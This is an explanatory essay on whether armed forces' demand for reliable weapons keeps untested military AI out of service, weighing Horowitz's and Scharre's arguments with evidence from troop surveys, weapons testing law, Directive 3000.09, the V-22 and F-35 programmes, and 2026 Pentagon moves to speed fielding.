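# Does the military need for reliable weapons hold back the fielding of untested AI?

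## What the two sides claim, and the terms they use

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that once required human perception or judgement, such as picking a tank out of a video feed, steering a drone after its radio link fails, or ranking targets for a commander. Some of this software controls weapons and some only advises people. Armed forces use both kinds in war. *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (Foreign Policy magazine, 2026) reports that American planners in the war on Iran used AI tools to digest intelligence, rank targets and assemble strikes. American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in that war.

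Defence analysts disagree about whether armed forces will keep AI out of service until it has been shown to work. Some expect soldiers' own demand for reliable weapons to hold it back, while others expect fear of rivals and the speed of combat to override that demand.

### The two claims

Michael Horowitz, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania who worked on emerging weapons at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, argues that commanders and operators have strong reasons to make sure their weapons are reliable and safe, because their lives depend on them and a weapon that is unreliable or unsafe does not work well. "Nobody wants their weapons to work more than militaries," he told the podcast host Jordan Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*.

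Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that a state that believes it is in a race may cut corners on testing and field accident-prone AI, even if no race exists.

Scharre's argument draws on two ideas from the study of rivalry between states. In a *security dilemma*, steps that one state takes for its own security make others less secure, so they respond in kind. One of his examples is poison gas in the First World War. Fear of French work on gas helped push Germany to develop its own, and soldiers on both sides suffered from a weapon that gave neither side a significant advantage. In a *race to the bottom on safety*, the version that concerns testing, rivals cut back their trials because each fears that the other will field first. For example, two navies building robot patrol boats might each drop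 their last season of sea trials after hearing that the other had done so.

Scharre accepts that armies want weapons that work. In *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he wrote that a system that may fail, or that an enemy could hack, is of little use to the force that owns it. In his 2021 article, he thinks that without competition, militaries might manage AI safety more or less satisfactorily, with some accidents. Horowitz concedes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that the risk is greatest when enthusiasm for an algorithm is strong enough to prompt deployment while serious reliability problems remain. The two men therefore agree on a good deal, and differ over how much pressure the demand for working weapons can withstand. Both also worked on the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. Scharre led the group that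 drafted it in 2012, according to the preface to his *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), and Horowitz oversaw the office that rewrote it a decade later.

### Weapons that choose, and software that advises

An *autonomous weapon* is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Navies have used one such weapon, the Phalanx, for decades. It is a rapid-firing gun that defends a ship against missiles, and when too many approach at once, its operator can switch on an algorithm that selects and fires at them. Horowitz counts about forty militaries that have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s.

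A weapon is autonomous if it, rather than a person, picks the target. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, therefore leaves out "fire-and-forget" bombs, ordinary drones, and loitering munitions (drones that circle until the moment to strike) when a person has already chosen what they will hit. This distinction is hard to apply in practice. *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive*, from the Lieber Institute at West Point, points out that the same gun used against rockets and mortar shells can fit several of the Pentagon's categories depending on its mode. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Noah Tan (2026) describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a drone swarm after a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The Pentagon's text does not settle whether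 a person has still chosen the targets if the drones then hunt for single tanks in the area.

States have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons to use in international talks (Congressional Research Service, 2026), which is one reason so much of the debate relies on the American directive. In June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that.

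*AI decision support* is software that recommends targets or courses of action to people who then decide. The American example is the Maven Smart System, a dashboard that combines open and classified information about enemy forces for senior commanders and can turn it into increasingly specific recommendations. In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, argue that the Pentagon should treat software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The distinction between weapons and decision support matters here because Horowitz worries little about an unreliable American drone swarm but much more about senior leaders who know little about AI and rely on its advice, since the procedures, training and incentives that apply to soldiers in the field do not necessarily apply to them.

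*Automation bias* means trusting a machine's output more than its record justifies. Horowitz gave an example on the podcast of the Texas National Security Review, *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026). Suppose an algorithm is right 80% of the time and its users treat it as right 95% of the time. Over a hundred contacts, they would expect five mistakes and get twenty. The standard military case dates from 2003, when American crews operating the Patriot, a highly automated air-defence missile system, fired on their own side in two incidents. People were supervising the system both times and did not stop it. Automation bias can occur even when the machine is reliable. Horowitz cites an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid.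 They missed events that the aid had missed, and they followed its advice against better evidence.

### Reliable is not the same as safe

*Reliability* is the probability that a system does what its user wants in the conditions where it is used. A rifle may never jam on a clean range but often jam in desert dust, and an infantryman in the desert cares only about its reliability there. *Safety* is the absence of harm that the user did not intend, to their own side or to anyone else. A bomb that stays on its rack until the pilot releases it is safe in that respect.

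A weapon can be reliable but unsafe, or safe but unreliable. Horowitz describes a missile that homes in on radar. A pilot who believes an enemy radar is out there launches the missile, which flies some distance, switches on its seeker, finds a radar and destroys it, all without supervision after launch. If that radar is on the roof of a school, the missile is reliable, because it did what the pilot wanted, but it is not safe, because it killed people the pilot never meant to harm. A missile whose motor never lights is safe for bystanders but unreliable, so it can't protect anyone.

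Horowitz conflates the two qualities when he says that weapons lacking either do not work well. He is right about a gun that might explode on its own crew. The claim is less obviously right for the radar missile, because whether the strike on the school was a failure depends on how the commander measures success. A commander who regards dead civilians as a defeat will call the missile defective, but one who judges it by the radars it destroys will order more.

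### Machines that learn from data

Engineers have long built automatic weapons by writing rules. The program compares sensor readings with conditions a person set in advance, and the weapon fires if they are met. In machine learning, the method behind most current AI, engineers show a program many examples, such as pictures with and without Russian tanks, and adjust the numbers inside it until its answers match the correct ones, without ever writing down what a tank looks like. Horowitz describes a munition that travels to a search area, turns on its seeker and uses such a program to check images until it finds a tank to attack. Some Ukrainian drones already use a more limited form of this to finish an attack when jamming cuts their link to the pilot in the last kilometre.

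A program of this kind learns only from its examples, which leads to *brittleness*, the tendency of a machine-learning system to fail when conditions differ from its training data. Its performance may decline somewhat or collapse. Scharre's 2019 paper gives the example of a self-driving car that is far safer than a human driver in one setting but steers into a concrete barrier in another. A military equivalent would be a classifier that learned to recognize tanks from summer photographs, then misses the same tank under snow and camouflage netting or mistakes a tractor for one. An enemy will also deliberately look for conditions that make the classifier fail.

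The failures are also hard to predict by inspecting the code. When a rule-based weapon attacks the wrong thing, engineers can in principle find the rule that allowed it and rewrite it. Reading a learned classifier's code tells them almost nothing about which images will fool it. Scharre adds that even after a failure, the cause may be hard to find. In 2017 JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the Pentagon, called deep neural networks (the large learned programs behind image recognition) immature in reliability, debugging, and the formal checks that engineers run on other software. AI has advanced enormously since then, but Foreign Policy's 2026 article still lists novel failure modes and vulnerability to manipulation among the risks of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and Horowitz agrees that they are not ready to run autonomous weapons.

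Older machines can be unreliable too. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system Oko, which used no machine learning, mistook sunlight on cloud tops for five American missiles. Engineers could understand that error once they knew of it, but to fix an error in a learned system they may have to retrain the program and repeat all the testing, because a change that corrects one mistake can introduce another.

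### From the laboratory to the unit

*Fielding* means giving a system to operational units for real use, as distinct from developing it or trying it out. A battalion that takes a new drone on deployment has fielded it, whereas flying the drone for a week at a test range is only a trial. Scharre lists the stages before fielding: research and development, experimentation, prototyping, technology maturation, production and testing.

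A small interceptor drone, which hunts other drones, illustrates the stages of developing a weapon. In research, engineers show that a camera and a classifier can tell a quadcopter from a bird. Soldiers experiment with rough versions to learn what the drone might be good for. A prototype joins the parts into one working machine, maturation makes that machine durable enough to survive rain and a night in a lorry, and a factory then makes it in quantity. Testing should find out whether the drone does what its makers promised. The most demanding part is *operational testing*, which means trying a system under realistic conditions, with ordinary users and a simulated enemy, before it is widely fielded. For the interceptor, infantry soldiers would launch it without help from the maker's engineers while another unit jams its signals and sends up decoys.

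In practice the stages overlap, and a programme can move slowly through one and quickly through the next. The F-35 fighter went into production before its first test flight, yet took 25 years to go from conception to its first operational deployment. Testing of the V-22, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, was also rushed even though the programme was long.

In the autumn of 2026 the Pentagon was moving fast on some parts of autonomous warfare and slowly on others. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, saying that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*). In his memorandum, Hegseth asks for a path to the command by October 2027, and in December officials were still setting deadlines to firm it up (Brandi Vincent,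 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). But the office in charge is already designing a way of buying weapons that emphasises "rapid testing and fielding" (National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*), and the Army wants to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery and combat vehicles by the 2028 fiscal year.

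Two days before that speech, Hegseth signed a memo on defences against drones, which the trade site ExecutiveGov described in *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. It forbids the services to repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk, allows ten days for legal reviews, and lets officials issue interim approvals while the longer paperwork continues. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use. The memo shortens a late stage of the process, but interim approval still requires test results that point to low or manageable risk, and a second review of an unchanged system may add little.

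For this reason, Horowitz's broadly correct observation that militaries are conservative about weapons cannot settle the dispute. An army may start late, argue for years over requirements and money, and then cut the final trials because it started late. Scharre locates the danger in those shortcuts, regardless of when adoption began. Conservatism can also keep out weapons that work. Horowitz gives the example of the American Civil War, when leading Union generals distrusted breech-loading and repeating rifles that were already mature and kept their soldiers on muzzle-loaders, which probably hurt the army. The reliability argument requires militaries to judge a weapon on evidence about whether it works, rather than resist it because it is new.

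### What the reliability argument needs

The demand for working weapons can keep untested AI out of service only if four things are true of the people who use those weapons.

1. Users suffer from failures. A ship's crew whose defensive gun misses an incoming missile pays at once. The pilot who launched the radar-seeking missile may never learn what stood under the radar.

2. They can detect unreliability, and can do so before the battle. A brittle classifier may score well on every range its owners possess, and automation bias leads people to overrate a machine that they have watched succeed.

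3. They have the power to refuse. Platoon leaders do not usually buy their own weapons; ministries buy for them. Officials who could say no face pressure too: under the September memo, anyone who rejects a request to use a counter-drone system must sign an explanation and send it up to a central task force.

4. Refusing does not cost them more than the failure would. Horowitz says that analysts of military AI too seldom ask what was doing the job before, and how well. An interceptor that stops six drones in ten is a bad bargain for a unit whose existing defences stop nine. A unit with no defences at all would be foolish to turn it down, tested or not.

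## Why commanders are expected to refuse weapons that fail

Many predictions of disaster from military AI assume that governments will act against their own interests, for example by letting an algorithm handle missile warning when a false alarm could start a nuclear war. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz asks why any government would do that. The article deals mainly with nuclear forces, but in interviews he applies the same reasoning to drones and other conventional weapons. Some premises of this reasoning are stronger than others.

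### Horowitz's premises

Horowitz starts from the claim that armed forces want equipment that works. Almost nobody disputes this, but it proves little on its own, since car buyers also want cars that work and still buy bad ones. His next premise, that unsafe weapons do not work well, is more important. If it is true, even a commander who cares only about winning has a reason to insist on safety.

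Horowitz considers the objection that armed forces knowingly use computer networks with security holes. He answers that such a network works well until somebody hacks it, whereas an algorithm can fail without any enemy involved, because its training data were poor or somebody applied it to the wrong job. That is a fair answer for an algorithm that fails often and visibly, but it is weaker for a classifier that performs well until the enemy repaints its vehicles, because to its owners that classifier looks much like the insecure networks they already tolerate.

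The people who use weapons also have a personal motive to refuse unreliable ones, because their own lives are at stake. Horowitz adds that a responsible person would have to activate any drone swarm and would answer for what it did. He told Jordan Schneider that autonomous weapons will be ready when they are at least as good as existing ones, and that he could hardly imagine a weapon run by a large language model passing the Pentagon's review. But he is confident only about the United States, and accepts that other armed forces might field swarms that people should worry about.

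Leaders also like to keep control of their forces, whether or not a machine works. Horowitz draws on the political scientist Dan Reiter, who argues that leaders keep the final say over escalation so that they can still back out of a fight. A leader who hands decisions to a machine gives up that option. But the wish for control can also make machines attractive. Horowitz worries more about autocracies than democracies, because autocrats distrust their own people and often their own soldiers. Pilots might turn a fighter squadron against the regime, whereas a few loyalists could run a large robotic force from a command post. Such a ruler may therefore see a machine that sometimes fails as safer than an officer who might rebel.

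Horowitz concluded on the Texas National Security Review podcast that systems that do not work "won't get fielded". He thinks the Pentagon moves too slowly far more often than too quickly. When critics point to alarming experiments and prototypes, he replies that such experiments show the process working as it should.

### Older versions of the argument

Effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, made the argument before him in online debates about autonomous weapons. Its defenders said that armed forces would probably not want machines that made serious errors much more often than soldiers do. Their opponents replied that such systems work well only until the world stops matching the training data or the programmers' assumptions. The defenders answered that soldiers' training does not match the battlefield perfectly either.

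The defenders also said the debate was only about machines good enough to replace people. This makes their position easy to defend, but they assume that armed forces will wait until machines are that good, which is the point in dispute.

*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) recounts how the computer scientist David Parnas resigned in the 1980s from a panel on software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for an automated shield against ballistic missiles. Parnas thought that nobody could make the software trustworthy, because nobody could test it under realistic conditions before the war in which it had to work. Although he was a scientist, he refused an unreliable system, as Horowitz expects commanders to do.

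Parnas described how ordinary military software came to work. Programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter to change it, and their debugging notes covered the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. The software that the armed forces relied on every day was, he wrote, "not likely to be correct", and became reliable only through such repairs. If he was right, Horowitz's claim that faulty systems don't get fielded is too strong for software, because armed forces fielded faulty programs and then fixed them. On his account, a military can tolerate an unreliable program if it has time to fix it between failures, and he objected to the missile shield because its war would last between 30 and 90 minutes, which left no time for repairs.

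### Three places where somebody could refuse

Soldiers' desire for reliable weapons, however strong, has no effect until somebody acts on it, whether in the unit, the commander's headquarters, or the offices that buy equipment.

A unit can refuse a system by leaving it unused. Soldiers can keep a new drone in its case, or switch off its automatic mode and fly it by hand. Advisory software is even easier to resist, because an officer can ignore the screen. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, notes that sceptical users sometimes intervene in an algorithm's decisions so often that they lose its benefit. Superiors may find this kind of refusal hard to notice. But it happens after fielding, so it limits the harm an untested weapon does without keeping it out of service.

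A commander can refuse to deploy a system, or allow it only in certain conditions, such as over open water and away from friendly troops. This has a wider effect than one platoon's reluctance, and staff officers elsewhere are more likely to hear of it. But the commander also answers to superiors and must choose from the alternatives available that day.

A service can refuse to buy a weapon, and of the three kinds of refusal, only this one stops a weapon before it reaches the troops. Horowitz says systems that contain AI are hard to validate fully, and that this is a key obstacle to their adoption in the American military. Services also reject systems because they prefer to keep people in charge. In 2016 Robin Rand, then head of the Air Force's Global Strike Command, said he wanted the B-21 bomber to have a crew, especially for its nuclear missions.

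The people in the most danger have the least say in which weapons are fielded. For the personal motive Horowitz describes to affect purchases, infantrymen's reports and complaints have to reach the officials who buy weapons, and those officials have to act on them.

### Ground troops and drones

Surveys can at least show whether soldiers distrust new systems. The best-known one, on drones, appears in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (Macdonald and Schneider, 2018). The political scientists Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider questioned about 450 Americans from all the services between 2014 and early 2015. Some were joint terminal attack controllers, who direct aircraft to strike targets near friendly troops, and others were joint fires observers, who help to find the targets. The researchers asked them to choose between crewed aircraft and remotely piloted drones in a range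 of scenarios.

Most controllers chose the crewed aircraft. Almost 90% did so when the enemy was close and the risk of friendly fire was high. *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018) quotes this figure to dispute it. *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones* (Askonas and Howard, 2018), also critical, cites the 63% who preferred a crewed aircraft when both the aircrew and the ground troops were in great danger. In interviews, controllers even said they would rather have one A-10, a ground-attack jet, with a pilot aboard than ten flown remotely.

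Macdonald and Schneider distinguish *confidence*, the belief that a drone can do the job, from *trust*, the willingness to use it for the job. A controller can have confidence in a drone without trusting it. Horowitz, citing their journal article *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies*, reports that soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones even when the two had identical capabilities. This is a problem for his argument, because it means the soldiers' preference rested on something other than capability. Some of the respondents wanted a pilot who shared their danger.

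Macdonald and Schneider found little sign that experience with armed drones reduced controllers' distrust of them, as it should if the distrust came from ignorance. Controllers who had directed armed drones in combat did not differ significantly from the rest. Respondents had directed drones in an average of 20% of their strikes. Those above that average preferred drones slightly more often, but if experience made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten. Contact with drone crews seemed to matter more. The share who preferred drones and the share with no preference were both twice as high among controllers with more than average contact with drone pilots. Chance would produce a result like that about one time in nine, so this evidence is only suggestive.

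Critics attacked both the sample and the conclusion. Colby Howard, who had directed air strikes in Iraq alongside Marine reconnaissance troops, and Jon Askonas attributed the distrust to unfamiliarity. Before about 2010, they write, there were too few armed drones outside special operations for most controllers to have worked with one. They also count one documented case in Iraq and Afghanistan of a drone killing or wounding American troops by mistake, compared with dozens for crewed aircraft. They admit that the comparison is rough, since there were more crewed aircraft, but it suggests that fear of friendly fire from drones had little to do with how often it had happened.

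Anderson and colleagues, a group of nine that includes Predator and Reaper pilots, add that fires observers are not qualified to control air strikes, and that about half of Marine controllers are aircrew from crewed aircraft. They also object that Macdonald and Schneider recruited by asking respondents to suggest other respondents, which tends to gather people who know and agree with one another. This undermines the statistics above, because the test behind them assumes a random sample. The 90% figure may still be roughly right for the people who answered, but it is unknown how far it holds for controllers in general.

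Their best evidence comes from the war against Islamic State, which began while the survey was under way. In the Libyan city of Sirte, more than 70% of Reaper strikes were "danger close", meaning near enough to friendly forces to risk injuring them, and some fell within 25 metres of them. A ground commander must explicitly permit each such strike, so commanders who could have refused the drones repeatedly accepted them. If controllers had used drones only for lack of anything better, the authors argue, the drones' share of strikes should have levelled off or fallen as more crewed fighters arrived. Instead it rose from about 7% of strikes in the region in 2015 to 9% in 2016. The authors attribute the rise to the Reaper's advantage in street fighting, where a fighter's smallest guided bomb could kill friendly troops along with the target, while the Reaper's Hellfire missile has a relatively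 small warhead.

The authors have an interest in defending their own aircraft, and strike counts record what controllers used from among the aircraft headquarters had sent, which may differ from what they wanted. Even so, if the survey result had meant that ground troops would refuse drones in close combat, drones should have carried out far fewer of the strikes at Sirte.

Anderson and colleagues also concede that poor radios and small weapon loads had held the Predator back at various times, and that since 2001 its crews had received less than 4% of the training time per flight hour that fighter crews received. This helps Horowitz, because controllers who distrusted drones in 2014 may have been judging them correctly, and may have changed their minds as the crews improved. CNAS (2018), the think tank where Scharre works, replied to the survey that drone pilots saw the battlefield as if through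 a drinking straw, and that better drones would remove many of the troops' concerns. Macdonald and Schneider can't settle whether the controllers were right, because they did not set out to check.

All of these drones had human pilots, who talked to the controllers by radio much as other pilots do. Anderson and colleagues expect controllers to deal with an automated combat aircraft quite differently, so the survey is at best indirect evidence about AI.

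### Officers and AI

In October 2023 Lushenko tested attitudes to AI directly in an experiment with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate the people from whom the armed forces will choose future generals and admirals. Most were between 36 and 55. He used a conjoint design, in which people rate versions of something whose features the researcher varies at random. Comparing the ratings shows how much each feature matters.

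Each officer read about a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology against an equal opponent. Lushenko varied nine features, including the system's purpose, its precision, its degree of autonomy, the civilian deaths that followed, the number of friendly troops it saved, and the rules that governed it. Officers rated nine versions on a five-point scale from strong distrust to strong trust, which he converted to a 0-to-1 scale. When he showed them the same version twice, their answers matched 87% of the time.

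Greater precision raised officers' trust in AI, from an average rating of 0.59 for systems with moderate precision to 0.62 for substantial precision and 0.70 for maximum precision. Officers also trusted AI more when it gathered intelligence (0.68) or protected troops (0.66) than when it carried out strikes. Some human control, effectiveness, and international regulation also raised trust. Lushenko had expected officers to trust AI more if adversaries were using it too, but he does not report this as one of the main influences.

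These results support Horowitz's premise that military people value reliability, and they give no sign that a rival's example makes officers less careful. But the effect is modest. Moving from moderate to maximum precision raised trust by 0.11, less than half of one step on the five-point scale. Even the least precise systems scored above the midpoint of 0.5, so on average the officers leaned towards trusting them. The experiment did not identify a level of precision below which officers would reject a system. Lushenko also told them how precise each system was, which a real commander would have to find out.

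Other studies had similar results. Lushenko cites 2025 research by Miron and colleagues, in which senior British officers judged AI by largely the same factors as in his own study. He also cites a survey of Americans in which errors, especially attacks on the wrong target, reduced support for fully autonomous weapons the most. But in an experiment by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, people who knew nothing about AI avoided it, while those who knew a little trusted it too much.

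### The rifles that generals kept out

Distrust can also keep out weapons that work. In the American Civil War, Union generals were slow to adopt breech-loaders, which are loaded from the rear of the barrel, and repeating rifles, which fire several rounds before reloading. Horowitz says the delay probably hurt the army, citing a 2015 article by Adam Jungdahl and Macdonald, who co-wrote the drone survey.

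The case shows what can go wrong when a service, rather than its soldiers, refuses a weapon. The generals made the decision, but their men had to load rifles from the muzzle under fire. It also shows how people can favor a weapon because it is familiar, not because evidence supports it. The generals knew the muzzle-loader's faults, and known faults can seem more tolerable than unknown ones. Askonas and Howard suspect that the air controllers made the same mistake. They write that a cavalryman in 1913, asked whether he would like the support of ten horseless carriages or one horse, might well have chosen the horse.

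Horowitz worries that armed forces will treat useful AI in the same way once early enthusiasm fades. A further difficulty for his argument is that a general who rejects every new machine will keep out untested AI only while AI seems strange to him. Once he is used to it, his earlier reluctance gives him no reason to ask for test results. Horowitz expects younger officers, who grew up using AI, to know its limits better, but his experiment with Kahn suggests that this depends on how much they learn.

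### Under fire and under orders

Soldiers answered these surveys in safety, and nobody had ordered them to use anything. Macdonald and Schneider define trust as willingness to use a drone, but they measured it by asking about hypothetical strikes in which a crewed aircraft was always available. A controller whose patrol is pinned down may have only one drone within reach. He might call it in even though he would prefer a crewed jet, and this would not contradict his survey answer.

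Officers may also be ordered to use AI they distrust. Lushenko notes that his officers "may have no choice but to adopt AI" if politicians and senior commanders direct it, although their rank gives them some say over how the services develop the technology and train people to use it. In a footnote, Horowitz imagines a similar conflict between armed forces that are reluctant to adopt unproven technology and governments that want it sooner because they expect wars at machine speed. If the government wins, the officers' distrust can no longer keep the weapon out of service and can affect only how often and how carefully units use it.

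Better evidence would come from records of refusal, such as how often units left an automatic mode off or commanders sent a system back, before and after a failure. Anderson and colleagues come closest, because they count what controllers did instead of asking what they would do. But they count only the strikes controllers called in and leave out any drones they turned away.

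## Testing rules and offices, and how they are cut short

Soldiers can choose not to use a weapon they distrust, but by then the government has already bought it. To stop an unproven weapon earlier, a government has to give particular officials specific duties, so that one must run realistic trials and another cannot approve the weapon until the results are in. The United States publishes most of its rules on this, and its auditors publish many of the lapses, so it is the best country for studying how such a system works and where it fails.

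### The law and the test office

Under Title 10 of the US Code, which governs the armed forces, a major weapons programme may build only a limited first run until it has completed its initial operational testing. This stage, which the Pentagon calls low-rate production, supplies weapons for the tests and keeps the factory working. It should also let soldiers try a few dozen of a weapon before the government pays for a thousand.

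Congress created an independent Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 because the services were testing weapons they had already decided they wanted. The president nominates the director, a civilian, and the Senate confirms the appointment. The director approves the test plans of large programmes, watches the trials, and reports to the defence secretary and Congress on whether the trials were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The Pentagon may not move to full production until Congress has that report.

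The defence secretary has to wait for the test report but does not have to follow it, so a weapon can go into full production even after a bad report. The law also limits production more than fielding, since a service may field weapons from early batches before the trials end. The law covers only the most expensive programmes, and a small drone programme may never cost enough in total to qualify.

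### Two aircraft that outran their tests

The V-22 Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter, shows what can happen when a programme drops tests. A rotor that descends too fast at low forward speed can sink into the air it has just pushed down and lose lift, a condition engineers call a vortex ring state. The V-22 programme planned 103 tests of this condition and ran 33. Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* cites the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress and blamed "schedule pressures". In April 2000 a V-22 crashed after entering a vortex ring state, killing 19 service members. Three more crashes during development brought the death toll to 30.

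The programme's manager later admitted that "meeting a funding deadline was more important" than finishing the tests. He presumably wanted a safe aircraft, but missing the deadline would have cost the programme money at once, while the hazard might never have appeared. No foreign rival was about to field a similar aircraft, so a funding deadline can override the demand for reliability even without an arms race.

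The process worked better at a later stage. The April crash happened during operational testing, before the V-22 was in general service. In November 2000 the director of DOT&E reported that the aircraft was not suitable for operational use, and after another fatal crash that December the Pentagon put off full production until 2005.

Scharre uses the V-22 to argue that armed forces tolerate dangerous equipment more readily than the reliability argument assumes. Between 2006 and 2020, accidents unrelated to combat killed more than 5,000 American service members, nearly 32% of all who died in that period. Officers regard such deaths as tragic but part of the work, and may press on with a new capability despite them if they think it is valuable. But Scharre also gives evidence against this argument: equipment built to military specifications is often tougher than its commercial equivalent, and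 the services accept extra size and weight to achieve this.

The F-35 fighter first flew in December 2006, and the Pentagon approved the first production batch in 2007, with almost all of the flight testing still to come. The Pentagon calls this overlap of testing and production concurrency. When testers find a fault, the manufacturer has to repair aircraft it has already delivered. In 2012 Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, called the decision "acquisition malpractice". The Pentagon did not approve full production until March 2024. By then the manufacturer had delivered more than 900 aircraft, enough to make up a fleet, though the program had technically stayed within the legal limit on early production.

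An engineer can correct a drone's program without taking the drone apart, so concurrency looks less costly for software, and it is tempting to field first and repair later, as Parnas's Navy programmers did. But correcting a learned classifier can introduce new errors, so concurrency saves money there only if somebody tests each new version.

### What Directive 3000.09 adds

Since 2012, the Pentagon has also had rules for weapons that choose their own targets. The current version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), sets testing rules for autonomous weapons and for semi-autonomous ones, which attack only the targets a person has selected. These rules apply at any price and by any purchasing route, so they cover the cheap drones that the statute misses.

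Suppose the Army wants a drone that circles over a stretch of front and attacks any tank its classifier recognises. Under the directive, the Army must test the drone in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts and uses practicable countermeasures, which would include decoys and camouflage. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new data. If the drone cannot finish its attack within the time and area its operator intended, it must break off or ask for instructions. After the first operational tests, the Army must check each software change for damage to critical safety features, and some changes may require new operational testing of the whole weapon.

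The directive's definition of failure covers jamming, decoys and unforeseen battlefield situations as well as coding errors. Officials must also minimise "unintended engagements", which include strikes that harm bystanders beyond what the law of war and the commander's intent allow. So under the Pentagon's own rules, testing should prevent strikes like the missile strike that destroys a radar on the roof of a school.

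But the directive sets no numerical standard for reliability. Testers need "sufficient confidence" in the weapon, and officials must reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". They do not have to minimize the risk by never attacking. An army could hardly work under a stricter rule, but this one leaves an official in a hurry free to decide that a higher error rate has become acceptable.

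The tank-hunting drone would also need senior review before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretaries of defence for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve development. They check that the design leaves commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that it accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that there is a plan for adequate tests. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The three officials must then verify that the trials assessed reliability under realistic conditions, that programmers can correct bad behaviour fast enough, and that somebody will monitor the weapon for changes in its surroundings or its data that could make it fail.

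A substantially modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures fall outside what the officials approved. This rule suits brittle software. A drone approved for use in the desert would probably need another review before being used against tanks in a snowy forest.

Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
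- autonomous weapons that a person supervises and that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they attack only objects;
- supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against objects;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jamming.

The Phalanx gun belongs to the second kind. These weapons still have to go through the tests. The directive also lets the deputy defence secretary waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver doesn't cover the separate section on testing, so on paper the Army would still have to test a drone that it rushed to the front, but no senior official would have to confirm that the Army had done so.

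The U.S. Department of Defense counts even a prototype as fielded once a unit uses it in operations, so a service cannot avoid the rules by calling its drone an experiment. Software that only advises commanders is easier to field because the directive applies only to weapons. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) proposes counting targeting software as a weapon, which would close this gap.

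Much of the enforcement falls to the services, which want the weapons and test their own systems. DOT&E oversees the testing standards but judges only the programmes under its oversight. It has a representative on the working group that advises the three senior officials, but no vote. Outsiders also disagree about the purpose of the 2023 rewrite. Breaking Defense, a trade publication, reported that the document had grown from 15 pages to 24, with new ethical principles and a flowchart for officials, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, wrote that the rewrite seemed designed to ease such weapons into the arsenal. Both readings may be right, since a programme manager who knows exactly which approvals he needs will get them sooner.

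### A smaller test office

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, roughly half its earlier staff, though the office's legal duties stayed the same. His memo cited an internal review that found redundant work and work that no law required.

The Pentagon then asked Congress to cut DOT&E's budget by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The same request included about $55 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops uncrewed vehicles and autonomous weapons and had $225 million the year before, Military Times reported. If Congress approved the request unchanged, the group's funding would rise more than two-hundredfold. The services would still have their own testers, and a smaller DOT&E could still reject a poor test plan, but it would have fewer independent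 observers at a time when there should be many more trials.

In January 2026 the Pentagon issued a memo on becoming an "AI-first" fighting force, and Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the obstacles to rapid fielding that he wanted to remove. Speaking at SpaceX, he called it unacceptable that staff work and committees took months or years. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an NPR report, quotes his reason, that military AI would be a race and that moving too slowly endangered the country more than "the impacts of imperfect alignment".

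Alignment means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people want from it, which is close to the definition of reliability. Hegseth therefore publicly ranked speed above having a machine that does what its user wants. Horowitz expects commanders to insist on reliability, but Hegseth, as head of the Pentagon, had concluded that a rival's speed was the greater danger.

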